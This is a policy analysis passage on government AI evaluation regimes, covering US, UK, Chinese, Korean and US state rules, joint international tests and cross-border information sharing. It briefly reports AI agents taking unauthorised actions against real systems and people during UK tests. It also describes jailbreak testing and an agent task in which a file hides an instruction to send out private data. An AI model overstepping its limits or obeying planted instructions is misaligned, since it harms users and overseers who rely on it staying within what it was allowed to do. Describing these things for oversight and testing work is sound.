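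| Body | Source of access | Tests before release | Can compel | Can block | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Agreements with companies | Yes, if the company agrees | No | No | Some evaluations |
| US review led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | The company's consent | Yes, for up to 30 days | No | Not under the order that created it | Neither its framework nor its benchmarks |
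| UK AI Security Institute | The company's consent | Yes, if the company agrees | No | No | Selected findings |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Compulsory filing | The company tests; officials review | Yes | Yes | Lists of approved services |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Power to investigate suspected breaches | No | Yes | Can order a breach to stop | Guidance on the law |
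| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers' reports | No | Only through the state's Attorney General | No | Yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's new AI office | Developers' reports, from 2027 | No | Only through the state's Attorney General | No | Yearly report |

### Testing by agreement in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests and did not cover every leading developer. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs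 Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The Center can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's consent. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, which is a reason for caution about a result unfavorable to a Chinese rival. But other laboratories can download the same weights and check the result.

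### Thirty days' access before release

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, led to Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, agencies led by the NSA develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can attack computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

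The developer of a covered model may give the government up to 30 days of access to it before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier proposal was for 90 days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets a model only after these partners have had it, so the total delay before public release can exceed 30 days.

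The Congressional Research Service identifies possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Because the benchmark tests hacking ability, a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify. Classifying the benchmark makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging its quality.

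The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In October it had still not published the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, lists what outsiders do not know: which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a good deal to testers in London and Brussels.

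### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Claude Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Americans lost access too, most likely because a company with millions of online customers cannot easily check each one's nationality. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

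On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

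Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It came about through several steps. Conner argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional, and that the July clearance of GPT-5.6 amounted to official permission to release a product.

People other than the president's opponents also hold this view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, argues that the supposedly voluntary order set up a mandatory system of prior approval. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the GPT-5.6 episode as settling whether the government had singled Anthropic out.

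The order rules out any mandatory licence or "preclearance" and invokes no statute that could support one. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, courts would probably stop any attempt to impose a permit system without such a basis. This reading of the order is sound, but it offers developers less protection than it seems to. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export law, which is separate from the order. Courts can also help only companies that sue, and OpenAI, which had a product waiting, had good commercial reasons to cooperate and launch two weeks later.

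The effect on those two companies in June and July was similar to licensing, but the system fell short of a normal licensing regime, which has published criteria, covers everyone in the same position, and gives refused applicants reasons and an appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls what happened the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and suggests that the administration was pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Because the government has not published the standard it applied, outsiders can't tell whether that is true or whether developers still wait for clearance before each release.

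The speed of the action against Mythos might still appeal to a government that wanted to stop a dangerous model. The Commission would normally have to hear from the provider before acting. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

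### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

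The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published some, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by 31 December 2026;
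- set minimum standards of its own for those controls by 31 January 2027;
- try to convene independent board members by the same date, so that they can check whether the company is keeping its promises.

A company can meet the accord's auditor deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. Each company also sets the standards it will be audited against. An auditor with good access could still learn more than the public knows now, and Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, has agreed to have an auditor. The accord gives the government no penalty to impose on a company that misses a deadline, so officials would have to rely on the kind of pressure they used in June.

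### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. It tests what advanced models can do, tries to break their safeguards, and measures how much the models help people with dangerous tasks. According to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues' *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

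The institute has to give companies a reason to take part. It has specialists whom few developers could hire for a single round of tests, and some of them know things about security threats that companies don't. A developer can also tell customers that a government laboratory examined its model, but neither benefit helps if the developer expects embarrassing results.

In July 2026, the same month as OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, the institute published an account of AI agents that had acted without authorisation during its capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report 19 such actions, against real systems and people, in ten evaluation runs. A few runs could account for most of these actions, so the total does not show how often an ordinary run goes wrong. A public tester can therefore cause the kind of incident it exists to prevent, and the AI Office will face the same risk if it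 starts testing agents.

The institute depends on companies but has still published unwelcome results, such as its finding that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in one set of tests. However, it cannot require a developer to change anything. If it found that a model could take down a power grid, it could warn the company and ministers, but ministers would have to look for another law that let them act.

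### China's filing system

China's interim rules, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot.

The company does most of the testing itself. It checks samples of its training data, compiles lists of forbidden keywords and puts test questions to the model, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. If that office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national regulator for a decision. An approved service receives a filing number, which it must display. Companies go through a simpler registration if they build a product on a model that another company has already filed. The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024.

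The Chinese system has pass marks, unlike the EU's AI Act. A national technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Finally, it must answer at least 95% of a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so a company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

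These figures make the assessment easy to administer, but they mostly measure what a chatbot says. The standard lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy. A model could get a perfect score and still be very good at hacking. The rules also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can develop and use a dangerous model internally without filing anything.

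China's regulator can inspect a service, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and block foreign services that break the rules. An opinion article from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, uses the Chinese government's veto over the output of AI products as a warning to the US government. The comparison is fair on one point, which is that any official who can hold up a release can attach conditions unrelated to safety. Those conditions are harder to detect when the criteria are unpublished.

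### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the most similar to the EU's AI Act of the laws covered here. In Schwab and colleagues' survey, only Korea and the EU bring models into scope by a capability threshold or by official designation. The Korean decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's. A developer whose system exceeds it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

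Schwab and colleagues found that the law's duties concern general risks, along with critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. The law does not single out catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control.

The paper is inconsistent about whether Korea obliges developers to test their models. According to the abstract, developers outside the EU have no binding evaluation duty, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean act as one. Article 30's wording supports the abstract. It requires companies that offer high-impact AI, such as software for hiring or medical care, only to *endeavour* to have it verified or certified beforehand, so a company that tried and failed to get a certificate would have met the duty.

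If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order the company to stop or correct the conduct. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so a large developer would be affected far more by an order than by a fine. The government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's thresholds for catastrophic risk include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

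California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, receives developers' reports. Every three months, large developers normally send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. California's law explicitly covers internal use, whereas European lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. All developers covered by the California law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

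The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might well not qualify. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither the Californian nor the EU rules require companies to report near misses.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules, for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 26 minutes. Employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. Members of the public harmed by a model have no claim under the act and would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

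New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private individuals cannot sue under the act. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that prohibition. Neither state can stop a release under these laws, and neither has a laboratory to test models.

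Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued after this summer's break-ins that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants compulsory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents, and more insight into how companies use models internally. California has partly adopted compulsory reporting and measures to give more insight into internal use, but its emergency office has no investigators who could examine a model.

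### How rare binding powers are

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI. They chose jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer but still have some influence, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. This excluded the United States and China. They found 101 relevant documents as of 30 July 2026, and 22% of the provisions in them were legally binding.

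Provisions on testing are even weaker. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six (about 4%) are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Most provisions name a type of test but don't define a passing result.

The jurisdictions have taken roughly four approaches:

| Approach | Examples | What can follow a bad result |
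|---|---|---|
| The law requires developers to test | EU | Corrective orders and fines |
| The state tests by agreement or as a buyer | United Kingdom, Canada, Japan | Publication, a report to a ministry or a lost sale |
| The state publishes methods that companies may use | Singapore, India | Nothing compulsory |
| An existing authority adds AI to its demands | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Pressure from a public buyer or financial supervisor |

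Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted laws that would impose duties on providers, but none has passed, and Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to pass in its present form.

The 22% figure has limitations. The researchers count each section of a document once, so a paragraph of advice has the same weight as an article that can lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. They acknowledge that basing their categories partly on the AI Act favours the EU. In some countries, a document's formal status is also a poor guide to how companies treat it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The finding on the eleven evaluation bodies is more reliable because it depends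 on each body's powers, not on how many paragraphs mention testing.

### Access by consent and access by order

Testing by consent has a clear advantage in timing. NIST's agreements covered models before release, when a developer can still change its plans, and it is uncertain whether the Commission can test at that stage. A company under orders will also tend to supply only what the order specifies, while a cooperative one can explain its model's quirks, lend its engineers and suggest tests that officials would not have thought to demand.

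The weakness of voluntary testing is that developers with careless safety teams, or with models they know to be dangerous, have the most reason to stay away. Regulators can therefore learn little from voluntary tests about the companies that never volunteered. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said Canada's voluntary code has this problem because the major developers have not signed it. Companies that cooperate can still choose which model to provide, as Anthropic did when it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency Mythos 5 instead of its newer model.

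Since June 2026, it has also been unclear how voluntary access is in the United States. Companies that agree to the 30-day review may value the testing, or they may want to avoid what happened to Fable. Fenwick points out that the federal government is a large customer too. This kind of pressure gives officials access without the safeguards that come with a legal power, such as a stated purpose, a deadline and judicial review.

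It is better for officials to have a legal power to demand access but normally get it by agreement. They would rarely need to use the power, but a company considering refusal would know that they could. However, engineers may talk less freely to a tester who can also fine their employer. Many countries deal with a similar problem in aviation by separating the people who investigate accidents from the people who punish airlines. Britain could do the same by leaving the AI Security Institute as it is and giving another authority the power to order access or restrict a model when the institute warns of a danger. The EU has given both jobs to the AI Office, so its testers will have to persuade engineers to speak openly even though the office may later take action against their employers.

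## Cooperation between regulators across borders

When a company releases a model worldwide, government testers in Brussels, London and Washington may all check it for the same dangers. Most leading developers are American, so the AI Office regulates companies whose engineers, records and computers are largely beyond its reach. Skilled testers are also scarce, and the Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. If one government has spent weeks finding out whether a model can break into networks, others could save a lot of work by using its results. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), said in a release from Britain's technology department, DSIT, that companies develop and deploy advanced AI globally, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too."

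So far, governments have cooperated much more on how to test models than on what their tests have found.

### The International Network

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU. China and India are not members.

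The members agreed on the new name and a revised mandate in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the Network's coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. The Network's work changed less, because its joint tests had focused on methods from the start.

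### Three joint tests

| Date | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 for the multilingual questions |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests; hacking, with Mistral Large only | Ten for the harmful requests |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models, some open and some closed | Agents facing fraud and handling private data; hacking | Nine for fraud and private data |

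In the first test, American, British and Singaporean teams gave one model the same benchmarks and got different scores. On school mathematics, Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

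On reading comprehension, the same model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The report describes no error, but the American testers had told the model to reason before answering and had spent more time refining their instructions. If the test had measured a dangerous skill with a legal limit of 80, only the American result would have put the model over the limit.

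For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways to get around a model's refusals. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing setups. A separate AI model graded the responses, and then each institute's staff checked the grades in languages they knew.

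*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. An automated grader disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the grader accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

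Some differences came from national law. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese responses, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to provoke a copyright violation was harmless there. Two regulators can therefore disagree about whether the same response is a failure.

In the hacking part of the second test, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations to see whether language affected the model's hacking ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking any of the second test's results as a sign that a model is unsafe or ready for release.

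The third test was on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes about 160 tasks on fraud and private data, in which the agents used simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and did slightly worse in the other languages overall. The two automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases.

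For the hacking tasks, Britain, Australia and the AI Office first ran the same baseline test on two models, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's success rate. UK AISI says this was Model F, but Seah and colleagues say it was Model E. Seah and colleagues are probably right, since they explain that Model F's other settings already limited how random its output could be.

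### Whose methods the members share

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) compared the members' roles and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain had a leading role in all three. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. Canada, though wealthy, has no recorded model runs in any of the tests, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may cover participants' work less fully than the leaders'.

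The AI Office has not led a test. It contributed to the analysis in the second test and ran models only in the third, which gave its staff practice in testing agents, mostly with other countries' methods. The second and third tests covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French, so the Office would have to check for itself whether a model's safeguards hold in others, such as Polish or Greek.

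Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025, so none covers the models behind the 2026 break-ins. Since mid-2025 the Network has published mostly guidance. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points members agreed on, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. The open questions included how much evaluators should share with one another.

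The Network's first best-practice document followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to score every model's output in the same way, but lets them adapt their prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. This addresses the problem from the reading-comprehension test, but the document covers only the simplest kind of evaluation. It doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards and harmful tendencies, or how to interpret results. A regulator investigating the break-ins would need guidance on all of these. The members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

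### What the AI Office can share

The joint tests relied largely on public benchmarks and models with open weights, so they raised few questions of confidentiality. Enforcement files are different. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission can send confidential information to a body outside the EU only if:

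- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the recipient is a "regulatory authority";
- a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection.

The third condition could exclude the AI Office's closest counterparts, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because they test models but do not regulate anyone. The Commission could argue for a broader reading, but a developer that objected to the transfer would have a reasonable case.

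In the hypothetical business network case, the Office could explain to its British colleagues how it built the network and scored the attempts, as long as it revealed nothing confidential about the company. To share the company's security documents or source code, it would need a confidentiality arrangement with a qualifying authority or, presumably, the company's consent.

Article 78 also preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings across borders, so the Office could probably warn another government that a model is dangerous. But this clause cannot allow the Office to share whole files freely, because the conditions for sharing with foreign regulators would then be pointless. The Office also cannot collect documents just to help a foreign body, since it may request only what is strictly necessary for its own work.

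Article 78 of the Act provides a confidential route for disclosing information to foreign regulators, but the route depends on arrangements that governments have to negotiate first. A 2025 article on the Oxford Law Blogs goes too far, at least for foreign regulators, when it criticises the Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to regulators.

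Information coming the other way faces obstacles too. For example, the US government keeps its hacking benchmark and its framework for pre-release reviews secret. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons and details of how to defeat safeguards. Withholding it is sensible, but makes the most important results the hardest to check. The three teams in the first joint test could not explain why their scores differed until they exchanged code and logs.

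### Foreign tests as evidence

Only the Commission, or experts it appoints, can carry out an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, so a British or American test cannot replace one. A foreign result alone therefore could not support an order to reduce a systemic risk.

A foreign institute's test results could still help the Commission build a case. The Office can ask a provider for any such results it needs to assess compliance. For example, if the UK institute told a developer in May that its model could break into business networks, and the developer told the Office in June that the model could not, the British result would be strong evidence of negligence, though the Office might still have to run its own test before ordering new safeguards.

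If a regulator uses a foreign institute's test result to justify a fine, the institute's relations with the developer could suffer. An institute that tests models only by agreement with developers may therefore not want a developer to discover that its work led to a fine. But under the European Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for a case accepts that the accused company may get access to it.

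The Commission could avoid some of these problems by appointing foreign specialists to test the model on its behalf. The results would then come from an official EU evaluation. Articles 3 and 4 of the regulation set no nationality requirement, though the specialists would still have to pass the usual independence checks.

European tests could also help regulators elsewhere. Christoph suggests that these regulators could build on the EU's work if enforcement produces useful, "portable" information about compliance. The Commission has not yet announced an evaluation, so they have no test results to use.

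### The Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is dated 9 November. Six countries signed it, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026): France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The United States and China did not sign.

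The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting models down. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

CeSIA is right about the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the EU's code of practice, which already sets deadlines for them to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Call could make more difference in a country such as Canada, which has no comparable law, if companies send alerts to its government.

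### The US–China channel and the UN proposal

In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could matter a great deal if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, because no arrangement obliges either country to tell the other. But neither government has a known duty to use the channel, and neither has announced an exchange through it.

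Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The call is not binding, because the Secretary-General cannot impose a framework. Governments would have to negotiate the rules and decide who could inspect a developer, and a year is a short time to do that.

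The EU wants a global agreement. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU renewed its efforts after the US midterm elections and is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the civil society groups and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to support it.

Of these efforts, only the International Network has visibly produced shared methods, and its members have not published a joint test of an unreleased model. The Paris Call and the US–China channel could produce shared information about incidents, but so far they are only promises, and the UN framework is still a proposal. The Commission could make progress sooner by negotiating confidentiality arrangements with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which would not require Washington's or Beijing's agreement.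 If those countries' testing institutes do not qualify to receive the files, they could name a regulator to receive them instead.
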